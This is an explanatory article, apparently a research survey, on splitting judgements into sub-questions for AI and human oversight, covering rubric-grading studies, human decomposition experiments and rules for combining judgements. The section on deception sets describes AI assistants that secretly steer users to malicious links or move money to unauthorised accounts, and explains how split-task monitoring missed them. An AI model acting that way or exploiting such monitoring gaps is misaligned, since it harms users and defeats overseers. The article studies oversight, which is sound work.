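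AI can also revise a split, though it may lack a reliable way to identify what needs fixing. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an AI editor rewrote the sub-criteria on which a panel of five AI judges disagreed most. On a dataset of summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement rose by the amount the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Disagreement may mean a question is unclear, but clearer wording can lead all the judges to the same wrong answer.

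### How many questions to give one judge

Deciding how finely to split a judgement means choosing how small to make each question and how many questions one judge should answer at a time. Akinwande and colleagues mainly studied the number of questions. All their judges were AI models from Anthropic's Claude family, so finding a person's limits would require separate experiments with human judges.

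The main test used PaperBench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published AI research. One part of it, JudgeEval, contains attempts that experts have graded against long lists of criteria. The researchers took one attempt with 116 criteria and had Claude Opus 4.8, their strongest judge, grade it in three ways. It judged all the criteria in one call (one request to the model), then all of them in one call with a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step, and then each criterion in a separate call. Every call included the whole attempt, so the researchers divided only the criteria.

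They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when most criteria have the same answer. If experts pass 90 criteria out of 100 and a careless judge passes all of them, they agree 90% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Two human experts in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, reached a kappa of 0.589 with each other, which is a rough guide to what counts as high.

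The table shows kappa for samples of different sizes from the list of criteria.

| Number of criteria | One criterion per call | One call, larger budget | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.631 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.691 | 0.671 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.569 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.598 | 0.604 |

With all 116 criteria, separate calls reached 0.789, compared with 0.604 for a plain single call and 0.598 for a single call with the larger budget. The advantage of separate calls over the larger-budget call grew from 0.04 with 8 criteria to 0.19 with 116. The plain single call did only slightly worse with 116 criteria than with 8, so the length of the list was not its only problem.

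For this task, the larger-budget call had a smaller total budget than the separate calls, although Akinwande and colleagues describe the two as equal. They capped its reply at 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), whereas the 116 separate calls could produce up to 1,500 tokens each, or 174,000 in total. The separate calls also read the attempt 116 times. Each of them had to give only a yes or no, so they probably used little of their allowance, and the result is still good evidence that a longer reply does not make up for a long list. It is weaker evidence that dividing the judgement beats any single call with equal computing power.

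The gain varied with the work being judged. Across four PaperBench attempts, the same judge gained an average of 0.098 by judging criteria in small groups rather than in one larger-budget call. On a second attempt with 174 criteria, the kappa of a weaker judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 0.025 with the larger budget to 0.165 with separate calls, which is a clear improvement but still poor.

In the legal test, lawyers had graded work on contracts with a median length of 34,000 tokens. When Opus 4.8 judged all the criteria in one call, its kappa fell from 0.672 with 4 criteria to 0.538 with 20. With the full list for each task, judging the criteria in groups of four gave a kappa of 0.655, compared with 0.612 for one call and 0.628 for the larger-budget call. The gains from grouping are small and come from only 13 legal tasks.

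The clinical test used the RoB 2 questions, the real counterpart of the drug-trial example. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest judge, scored 0.340 with all the questions in one call and 0.416 with one question per call. Giving the single call a larger budget made no difference. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 showed no reliable gain from dividing the questions, and Opus 4.8's agreement was 0.053 lower with divided questions than with the larger-budget call. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that 22 questions at once are too many for a weak judge but manageable for a strong one.

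Dividing the work did not help on three other kinds of task. Opus 4.8 judged software fixes that could be checked by reading each one. It was somewhat better at telling good fixes from bad when it saw 64 together than when it saw 8, and dividing the 64 made it slightly worse. When judges checked simple facts in biographies against Wikipedia, agreement hardly changed with the number of facts or the size of the groups. When Haiku 4.5 checked lists of multiplications, it was right every time in a single call with more room and an instruction to work step by step.

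Akinwande and colleagues also found that dividing the criteria made judges less likely to be fooled by a more favourable presentation of the same work. It helped much less when the presentation argued persuasively for each criterion.

### Why bigger groups can be better

To explain these results, Akinwande and colleagues propose a simple model of the chance that a judge notices a failed criterion:

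$$P(\text{noticed}) = \rho \cdot g(b/n) \cdot h(n)$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of criteria in one call, $b$ is the call's budget, and $\rho$ is the probability that the evidence can expose the failure. The function $g$ (unrelated to the combining rule above) rises or stays level as the budget per criterion increases. The function $h$ stays near 1 until the list exceeds the judge's capacity, then falls. If one call gets four times the budget to judge four times as many criteria, $b/n$ stays the same but $h(n)$ may fall. Shortening the list can reverse that loss, but increasing the budget cannot. On the multiplication task, a model of this form accounted for 91% of the variation in agreement across different budgets and list lengths.

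This model implies that smaller groups are never worse at catching failures, but in one test, grading one criterion at a time was worse overall than grading in groups of 32. Sonnet 4.6 graded distinct criteria from the first PaperBench attempt and reached a kappa of 0.860 in groups of 32, 0.734 with one criterion per call, and 0.697 with all the criteria in one call. The groups of 32 used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as single-criterion calls, because the judge reread the attempt far less often. Akinwande and colleagues give no margin of error for this comparison. The 0.860 cannot be compared with the 0.789 in the table, which comes from a different judge and selection of criteria.

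One possible explanation is false alarms, where the judge rejects criteria that the work meets. These lower kappa, but the formula covers only failures that the judge catches. In the multiplication task, Akinwande and colleagues saw more false alarms when a judge had a generous budget and only four items to check. A judge with a single criterion might likewise look too hard for a fault. Neighbouring criteria might also help the judge understand what the list requires. The study did not test either explanation on PaperBench.

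When the list of criteria is short, having the model fill in a table can replace splitting the list into groups. In the legal test, Sonnet 4.6 did as well judging all the criteria in one call as in groups of four when it first filled in a table with a supporting quotation for each criterion. On PaperBench, the table worked nearly as well as splitting for Opus 4.8 with 16 criteria, but with 116 criteria it gave 0.570, compared with 0.743 for groups of four.

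Other studies also suggest that dividing a judgement helps most when the judge has a lot to do. In *RubricEval* (2026), AI judges were more accurate with one criterion per call than with a whole checklist, though the separate calls were slower and cost more. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI judges detected research agents' errors more accurately when examining single steps or passages than when examining everything at once.

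In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit with only five criteria. Twelve AI judges compared pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Separate calls lowered agreement with human verdicts by a negligible 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 3 points when the judges had to give reasons. Separate calls also made the explanations twice as long, but these matched the human verdicts slightly less often. Five criteria may be too few to overload a judge.

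### How small to make each question

Making each question smaller is riskier than giving each judge fewer questions. In another experiment, Akinwande and colleagues had an AI break each criterion into two to four smaller checks. A judge answered them, and a further model call turned the answers into a verdict on the criterion without rereading the work. On the first PaperBench attempt, this raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa from 0.738 to 0.857 but barely raised Opus 4.8's. Agreement fell by 0.097 for Sonnet and 0.152 for Opus on the legal work, and by 0.174 for Sonnet on the clinical questions.

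Criteria for reproducing research often consist of separate facts that a judge can check, such as whether the code uses a particular setting. But whether a trial handled its dropouts properly depends on how several facts fit together, and the call that combined the answers could not go back to the report to check this. The smaller checks also led both judges tested on the clinical questions to answer "no information" less often, even though experts had given that answer where the report did not settle the question.

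Adding a challenge to each question carries a different risk, because a judge who reads only the challenge may reject sound work. When Sonnet 4.6 read only a sceptical AI's argument that each criterion was unmet before deciding, its kappa on the same PaperBench attempt fell from 0.738 to 0.601. When one AI looked for support, another looked for faults, and a third call settled their disagreements, kappa rose to 0.779. Human overseers who hear only from a critic may also reject sound work, although this experiment did not involve people.

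The best size for a factual claim may depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) compared AI checkers on claims of different sizes and found that each was most confident at a different size, though higher confidence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

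## What people judge better and worse in pieces

Most of the evidence in the previous section came from AI judges, but recursive reward modelling depends on human judges, who have different strengths and weaknesses. A person with no training in chemistry may recognise a scam at once but be unable to judge a chemical argument, however finely someone divides it. When researchers have asked people to work from pieces, splitting has helped on some tasks, made little difference on others and led to much worse answers on a few.

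### Estimating a number from its parts

Long before language models, forecasting researchers studied a simple kind of decomposition, in which a person estimates a number by estimating its factors and multiplying them. For example, one can estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark as the population times the average number of pineapples a person eats in a year times the fraction of a year that a pineapple spends in a shop.

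MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, expected splitting an estimate into parts to help only when the number being estimated was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. They checked this against the results of two published studies. Splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain values, but not on six without such values.

A little arithmetic shows why the gain should depend on the problem. Errors in a product are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where being off by a factor of two counts the same in either direction. Let $\sigma$ be the typical error of each part on that scale, $k$ the number of parts, and $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two parts. The typical error of the product is then

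$$\sigma \sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}$$

Suppose each of the three pineapple estimates is typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. That is a large improvement for someone whose direct guess would be off by a factor of ten, but someone who could have guessed the total to within a factor of 1.5 does worse by splitting the question.

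Correlated errors make the final estimate worse. If a person overestimates every part to the same degree, the errors don't cancel and the final estimate is off by a factor of eight. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplicative splits as especially sensitive to errors of this kind. It adds that people mostly use decomposition for very large numbers, such as millions, and for quantities in unfamiliar units.

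Overseers rarely reach a verdict by multiplying, but the same comparison applies. Their answers to the smaller questions must be much more reliable than a direct judgment of the whole, not just slightly more, for the verdict to be better after the errors in those answers combine.

### Judging one step of an argument

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to consider the claim at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if they thought it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

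The judges never saw the review. One judge might see one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an average argument had about four steps. An argument passed only if every step was likely to be valid according to the judges' combined estimates.

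The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the main claim, with no evidence, could not tell which claims were true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. The split version classified 69% of the claims correctly, passing 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones.

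The 69% figure is favourable because Ought chose the settings for combining the estimates after seeing the results. Three other settings gave 67%, 59% and 55%, and a judge who rejected every claim would have scored 51%. The comparison with people who saw no evidence shows only that the judges didn't already know the answers. A fairer test of splitting is to compare it with a version in which each judge saw the main claim and all its quotations at once, without subclaims. That version reached 65% with its own best settings, and the experiment could not show whether the two really differed.

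Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate of the chance that a claim was true was usually above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false.

Ought then examined the mistakes under one fixed setting, where nine false claims passed. In eight of those cases, judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. They gave no evidence that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the reviewer in fact admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and none showed that this evidence was missing.

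Missing context also caused problems. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and its supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but they were hard to condense into a short quotation. In the same setting, 12 true claims were rejected, and in half of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as it can be when a reviewer praises a film over a whole paragraph without saying in any one sentence that it is good.

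### Letting an AI split the question

Those reviews were about a page long. OpenAI applied the idea to longer texts with its book-summarising system, where people could judge summaries of short passages instead of whole books. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, describe that work as an early success for decomposition on a realistic task. Their own experiment covered a wider range of tasks and had mixed results.

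In one study, the AI model GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. A human rater had to answer any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could override the other answers. GPT-5-mini then turned all the answers into a final one. On average, each question had about nine subtasks, and raters had to answer about two of them. The 59 raters came from an online platform and were not experts in the subjects.

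Xu and colleagues tried this only on the questions GPT-5-mini was least confident about, and their main results cover 122 of them. Other raters answered the same questions either alone or after seeing the model's two most likely answers with explanations. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers, using the majority answer where people were involved.

| Question set | Questions | People alone | People shown two answers | People given subtasks | AI alone |
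|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 7 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
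| Web of Lies (deception) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Compared with people working alone, the split gained 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but lost 41.7 on GPQA Diamond. These differences are less dramatic than they look, since the gains on FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam are two questions each.

FACTS Search is still the most convincing success, because people given subtasks did better than both unaided people and the AI. The accuracy of individual ratings also rose, from 32% to 49%. The questions that went well, such as which politician joined a council in the same year as two other events, required several facts that can each be looked up separately. GPT-5-mini was often unsure of these facts and passed about half of the subtasks to raters, who could search the web.

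The larger gain on QuALITY is much weaker evidence about human judgement. GPT-5-mini was confident about nearly everything in the stories and passed only about one subtask in 200 to raters. The final score was the same as the AI's score without people. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks directed raters to the relevant passages, but raters supplied almost none of the subtask answers, so a simpler explanation is that the AI answered the questions itself.

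With splitting, raters got two Humanity's Last Exam questions right, both very specialised. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other was about textiles. Splitting gave raters something definite to look up. Raters who saw two suggested answers also got two questions right, so it is unclear whether splitting made the difference.

On GPQA Diamond, the one correct answer was to a question about a chemical synthesis, which divides naturally into steps because it proceeds reagent by reagent. The other 11 questions required people to satisfy several constraints at once, for example by working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum and its symmetry. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.9, didn't ask the raters anything and reached the wrong answer.

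The fall from six to one may overstate the harm. The correct option was always listed first in this set, and people chose the first option more often here than in other multiple-choice sets (38% compared with 21%). This may have raised the score of people working alone. Experts might also have done better with the subtasks than lay raters did.

The score on BIG-Bench hardly changed. One kind of failure occurred on some logic puzzles, where GPT-5-mini made a subtask of translating each character's statement into formal logic, and did so with complete confidence. It created no subtask for the hard part, which was working out which combination of statements could be true.

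The paper is inconsistent about whether raters given subtasks saw the AI's answers. Its method and interface descriptions say that each subtask appeared with the AI's proposed answer. Its results discussion says that raters worked without seeing the AI's answers, and uses this to explain why they did not seem to rely on the AI too much. That explanation fails if they did see the answers. Raters who saw two suggested answers improved by 17 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. Raters given subtasks showed no clear change on either.

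Outside the three deception sets, people got 34 of 105 questions right alone, 34 with suggested answers and 36 with subtasks. On this evidence, splitting these questions into subtasks made almost no overall difference.

### The question that disappeared

The task in the deception sets is to judge whether an AI assistant in a transcript is behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to do something, such as click a suspicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does its assigned job while also pursuing a harmful one. In Web of Lies, an assistant argues for a false answer. Each set also includes innocent transcripts.

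With subtasks, all 17 answers were wrong. The paper's detailed results show accuracy falling to zero, a drop of 57 points on Hidden Agenda, 17 on SHADE-Arena and 100 on Web of Lies, though one passage describes this as a gain of zero.

Xu and colleagues read the subtasks to find out why. In one Hidden Agenda transcript, the tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about gardening topics such as weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. None covered what the tutor was trying to do. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The 14 subtasks covered topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and the AI answered all of them confidently without consulting a rater. For Web of Lies, the subtasks did include checking the false claim, but people were asked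 about sources and alternative motives, not whether the assistant was being deceptive.

GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of each conversation but left out the question that raters were supposed to answer, so the verdict would be worthless even if every sub-judgement were correct. This is an extreme failure of the requirement that a split be exhaustive. Raters had little chance to correct it because they received only 4% of the subtasks for Hidden Agenda and 2% for SHADE-Arena.

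A score of zero is still surprising for a yes-or-no question. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the full sets were deceptive, so someone who always answered "not suspicious" would normally get some right. Perhaps the 17 selected transcripts were nearly all deceptive, or perhaps some of the final answers were about gardening or spreadsheets and gave no verdict on the assistant.

When people saw the whole transcript and two suggested answers, they got 13 of the same 17 questions right, so they were not generally bad at this task. On the larger Hidden Agenda test set, unaided people were slightly more accurate than the AI, at 83% to 82%. They noticed social manipulation, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. Such social manipulation often develops over a conversation, and a judge who answers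 questions about the conversation's subject matter may never look for it.

Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write questions about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour in one part of the conversation fits its stated goal. They also suggest dropping the split for such tasks and showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

### Answers filled in before the person arrives

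Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, adopted a version of the first proposal in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. In their procedure, iterative subtask delegation, the AI first states the overall objective and explains how each subtask relates to it. It then fills in the answers it is confident about, which the rater can edit, and leaves the others blank. After the rater responds, the AI can split unresolved subtasks again. Finally, it combines the answers into a response for the rater to review.

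This much larger study covered 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 416 raters across all its conditions. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters as the group's answer for each item. Groups were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with subtasks from the AI model Gemini 3 Flash.

That small rise conceals two much larger changes. When Gemini's own answer to an item was right, the groups' accuracy rose by 11.5 points. When Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was right on about 63.5% of the items, so the changes combine as follows:

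$$0.635 \times 11.5 - 0.365 \times 14.4 \approx 7.3 - 5.3 = 2.0$$

An overseer is most useful when the AI is wrong. Per 100 items, on average, people working alone corrected about 13 of Gemini's errors, while people given subtasks corrected about 8. Overall accuracy was still higher with subtasks, so a developer who looked only at that measure would conclude that splitting the task had improved oversight.

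The next table gives percentages of correct answers for the 3,163 items that the team used for testing.

| Dataset | What people judged | People alone | People given subtasks | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-Aware | Questions about bias and fairness | 38 | 72 | 72 |
| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent is behaving suspiciously | 60 | 72 | 72 |
| BBEH-Safety | Puzzles, sarcasm and humour | 40 | 48 | 47 |
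| CulturalBench | Statements about cultures | 71 | 73 | 67 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's message is deceptive | 47 | 48 | 43 |
| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should do a task | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 46 | 45 | 49 |
| FACTS | Facts to look up | 80 | 77 | 89 |

In the three datasets with large gains, people ended up within about a point of Gemini's score. We would expect this if raters mostly accepted its answers, although they could also have reached a similar score by getting different items right. Where people had already matched or beaten Gemini, they gained little or nothing.

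The procedure made it easy to accept the AI's answers. On CulturalBench, the only dataset for which the paper gives this figure, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and 86.5% of sessions had no blanks. Raters therefore spent most of their time reviewing answers instead of working them out. Reading a plausible answer before thinking about the question may make it harder to reach a different one.

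One Attune item shows how this can happen. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters had to say which of two replies the user had preferred. All three raters working alone chose correctly. Three others received subtasks with answers already filled in by Gemini, which favoured the second reply as more empathetic and better overall. One subtask was the original question with Gemini's answer attached. All three of these raters chose the second reply, which was wrong. They spent 57 to 347 seconds on the item, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for those working alone, so they had not just rushed. However, Attune is an imperfect test because raters did not see the earlier conversation that the user had in mind.

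Answers filled in by the AI can mislead people even when the AI would have solved the whole problem. A FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters did not see it. They saw the subtasks, with some names and dates filled in. Each of the three raters built on a different fact and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three people who worked alone found the right answer.

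Over-reliance also occurred when the task was not split, among raters who saw up to three complete answers suggested by Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without the model's confidence. They were right on 20.6% of the items that Sonnet had got wrong, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. These results therefore do not support the hope that working through the pieces would make people think more independently. Raters given subtasks also reported higher confidence in their answers than people working alone.

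Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected the conditions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters to conditions at random. Some groups were small enough that a few careful or careless raters could have shifted the averages. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements for SafeAgent, compared with 43 for the version with subtasks.

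Answer formatting also distorted the results on CulturalBench, which required four true-or-false judgements per item. The team's software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in the wrong form. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from people given subtasks, because their interface limited what they could enter. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the task on that dataset until the team corrected the problem.

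Differences of this kind could produce a gain as small as two points. The 14-point drop where Gemini was wrong is harder to explain this way, especially as the drop was similar with both forms of help. But only an experiment with random assignment could show how much of the drop the filled-in answers caused.

### Which tasks gained

Whether splitting a task helps depends partly on how well people judge the whole. Both studies drew questions from FACTS Search, yet splitting seemed to help in the first and not in the second. In the first, the questions were ones the AI was unsure about, and unaided people got fewer than half right. In the second, unaided people were right 80% of the time, so splitting had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it. This fits the finding about extreme and uncertain quantities, although the two studies also used different AI models and procedures.

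The tasks also differ in whether a piece makes sense on its own. A person can look up when a politician took office without knowing why anyone wants the date. But the meaning of "kids" in a film review depended on remarks elsewhere in the review, and the chemistry questions required several constraints to hold at the same time. In these cases, a judge can answer each small question sensibly and still have no good way to reach the verdict.

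The subtasks also have to include the question that decides the answer. GPT-5-mini left that question out when it split the logic puzzles and the deception transcripts. When Gemini had to state the objective first, people given subtasks did better on SHADE-Arena than people working alone. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that stating the objective helped, because Shi and colleagues also changed the model, let raters review the final response, and used 106 transcripts where the earlier study had reported on six.

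The number of pieces explains less. In the first study, FACTS Search questions had the fewest subtasks, about five on average, and SHADE-Arena transcripts had the most, about 13. But decomposition helped on Humanity's Last Exam, with ten subtasks per question, and hurt badly on GPQA Diamond, with seven. Xu and colleagues suggest a limit of five or six subtasks so that people don't lose track of how the pieces connect, but they haven't tested this limit yet.

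Finally, the results depend on which pieces the person answers. FACTS Search went well in the first study when the AI recognised which facts it was unsure about and left those to people. Both procedures use the AI's confidence to choose which pieces people answer, which worked badly for deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception sets, and none was much better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

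## Combining the sub-judgements into a verdict

Overseers can get every sub-judgement right and still reach the wrong verdict if the rule for combining the judgements does not suit the problem. The rule also determines how much mistakes matter, since small errors mostly cancel out under some rules, while a single error can decide the verdict under others.

### Every step must pass

The strictest rule approves an output only if it passes every check. If $a_i$ is 1 when piece $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict is

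$$V = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_k$$

Requiring every step to pass suits a deductive argument, where one invalid step leaves the conclusion without support. But every extra step gives the judges another chance to reject a sound argument.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps, a different person judges each one, and their errors are independent. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time, a completely sound argument passes with probability

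$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

These judges are right about 19 sound steps in 20, yet together they reject nearly two-thirds of sound arguments. Now suppose one step is bad and its judge misses the fault 30% of the time. The argument passes if that judge misses the fault and the other 19 accept their steps:

$$0.30 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.11$$

The results are the same if the steps form a tree with several levels, because the conclusion still needs all 20.

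One remedy is to have three independent judges decide each step by majority vote. The majority wrongly rejects a sound step about 0.7% of the time, so a sound argument passes about 86% of the time. The chance of missing the bad step falls from 30% to about 22%, but the unsound argument passes about 19% of the time, up from 11%.

A flawed argument passes more often under voting because single judges had usually stopped it by rejecting a sound step. They had a 62% chance of rejecting at least one of the 19 sound steps, which blocked the argument even when the bad step went unnoticed. Voting cuts that chance to 13%. Approval under voting is still stronger evidence that an argument is sound. If half of all arguments are sound, 82% of those that pass under voting are sound, compared with 76% under single judges. But voting is worse for an overseer who mainly wants to keep bad arguments out.

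Voting gains nothing if the three judges always make the same mistakes, and the figures go back to 36% and 11%. Voting can also do harm when a fault is persuasive. If each judge independently misses it 60% of the time, the majority misses it 65% of the time.

A 5% error rate may also be optimistic. Ought's participants often disagreed about the same step, and in one audit by Akinwande and colleagues, AI judges with too many criteria to check wrongly decided that the work failed 74% to 88% of the criteria it met. The calculation also assumes that a bad argument has its fault in one step where somebody could find it, which is not always true.

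### The discursive dilemma

Voting on each step can also produce a verdict that most of the voters reject. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example from legal scholarship. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and they breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
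|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons consistently, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes on the conclusion.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, along with the claim that both are true and the negation of that claim. Each person's judgements must be complete (they accept every proposition or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from their other judgements). No rule can always produce collective judgements with these same properties while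 meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgements.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if people exchange their sets of judgements.
- **Systematicity:** the collective judgement on a proposition depends only on people's judgements about that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

A group can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that restricting the judgements people may hold is enough. Majority voting is consistent if the people can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. The three judges can't be ordered this way, and an overseer can't count on real judges to fit such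 an ordering.

Recursive reward modelling may also avoid the theorem by giving different questions to different people. This abandons anonymity, because it matters who answers which question. It also abandons systematicity, because the combining rule produces the conclusion without a vote on it. The verdict is then always consistent with the answers, but every participant might reject it if they saw the whole problem.

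Another of List and Pettit's examples shows how. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee accepts two of these conditions and rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet if each employee judges a different condition, and happens to get one they accept, the combined verdict is to give up the pay rise. Because nobody voted on the conclusion, the verdict doesn't show that all three oppose it.

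The combined verdict can still be right. Suppose three independent judges assess two premises, and each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time. If both premises are true, voting on the premises accepts the conclusion 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If one premise is false, voting on the premises wrongly accepts the conclusion 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. As in the 20-step argument, voting on the parts accepts more sound conclusions but also more unsound ones.

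### Weighted sums and PaperBench's rubric tree

Many rubrics let strengths make up for weaknesses. If $w_i$ is the weight of piece $i$, the score is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_k a_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula repeatedly. The team wrote a tree-shaped rubric for each of the 20 papers that AI agents had to reproduce. Each tree starts with a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions. The team divided this into more specific requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, or leaves.

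A judge passes or fails each leaf. Each requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, up to the overall score at the top, which is 55% in one example. Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand to reflect each requirement's importance relative to its neighbours, regardless of difficulty. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, but the team acknowledges that many other rubrics would be equally valid.

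Partial credit helps to measure progress but can mislead an overseer who has to approve the work. Imagine a rubric with a weight of 2 for writing the code, 1 for running it and 1 for matching the paper's results. An agent that writes all the code correctly, completes half of the runs and matches none of the results gets

$$\frac{2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0}{4} = 62.5\%$$

It has not reproduced any results. Starace and colleagues note that they could have used only the leaves about results, since replication means matching the results, but they included the others so that scores would rise as agents improved. The choice of leaves makes a large difference to the score. OpenAI's o1 scored 43% on a version that graded only the code and 24% on the full benchmark.

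PaperBench's trees also don't specify which earlier requirements in a list the later ones depend on. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could record these dependencies.

Judging errors distort a weighted average much less than they distort the verdict of a rule that every piece must pass. Starace and colleagues' AI judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of leaves. Suppose it is equally accurate on passes and fails, its errors are independent, and a rubric has 100 equally weighted leaves. A perfect submission would almost never pass every leaf, but its average score would be 83%, typically varying by about 4 points. A submission that met no requirements would average 17%. The errors narrow the range of expected scores without changing their order, so the scores are better for comparing two submissions than for deciding whether one is good enough.

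### Letting a person make the final decision

When a person weighs the sub-judgements and decides, the verdict is

$$V = H(x, a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k)$$

Here $x$ is the output, if the person sees it, and $H$ is the person's own way of weighing everything up. This lets the person respond to something none of the questions covered, but people are often poor at this weighing.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human predictions with simple formulas that used the same information. The formulas put every measure on a common scale and added them up with equal or random weights. The random weights always had the right sign, so a better test score never counted against a student. The table gives the correlation between the predictions and the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

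| What people predicted | People | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient had psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
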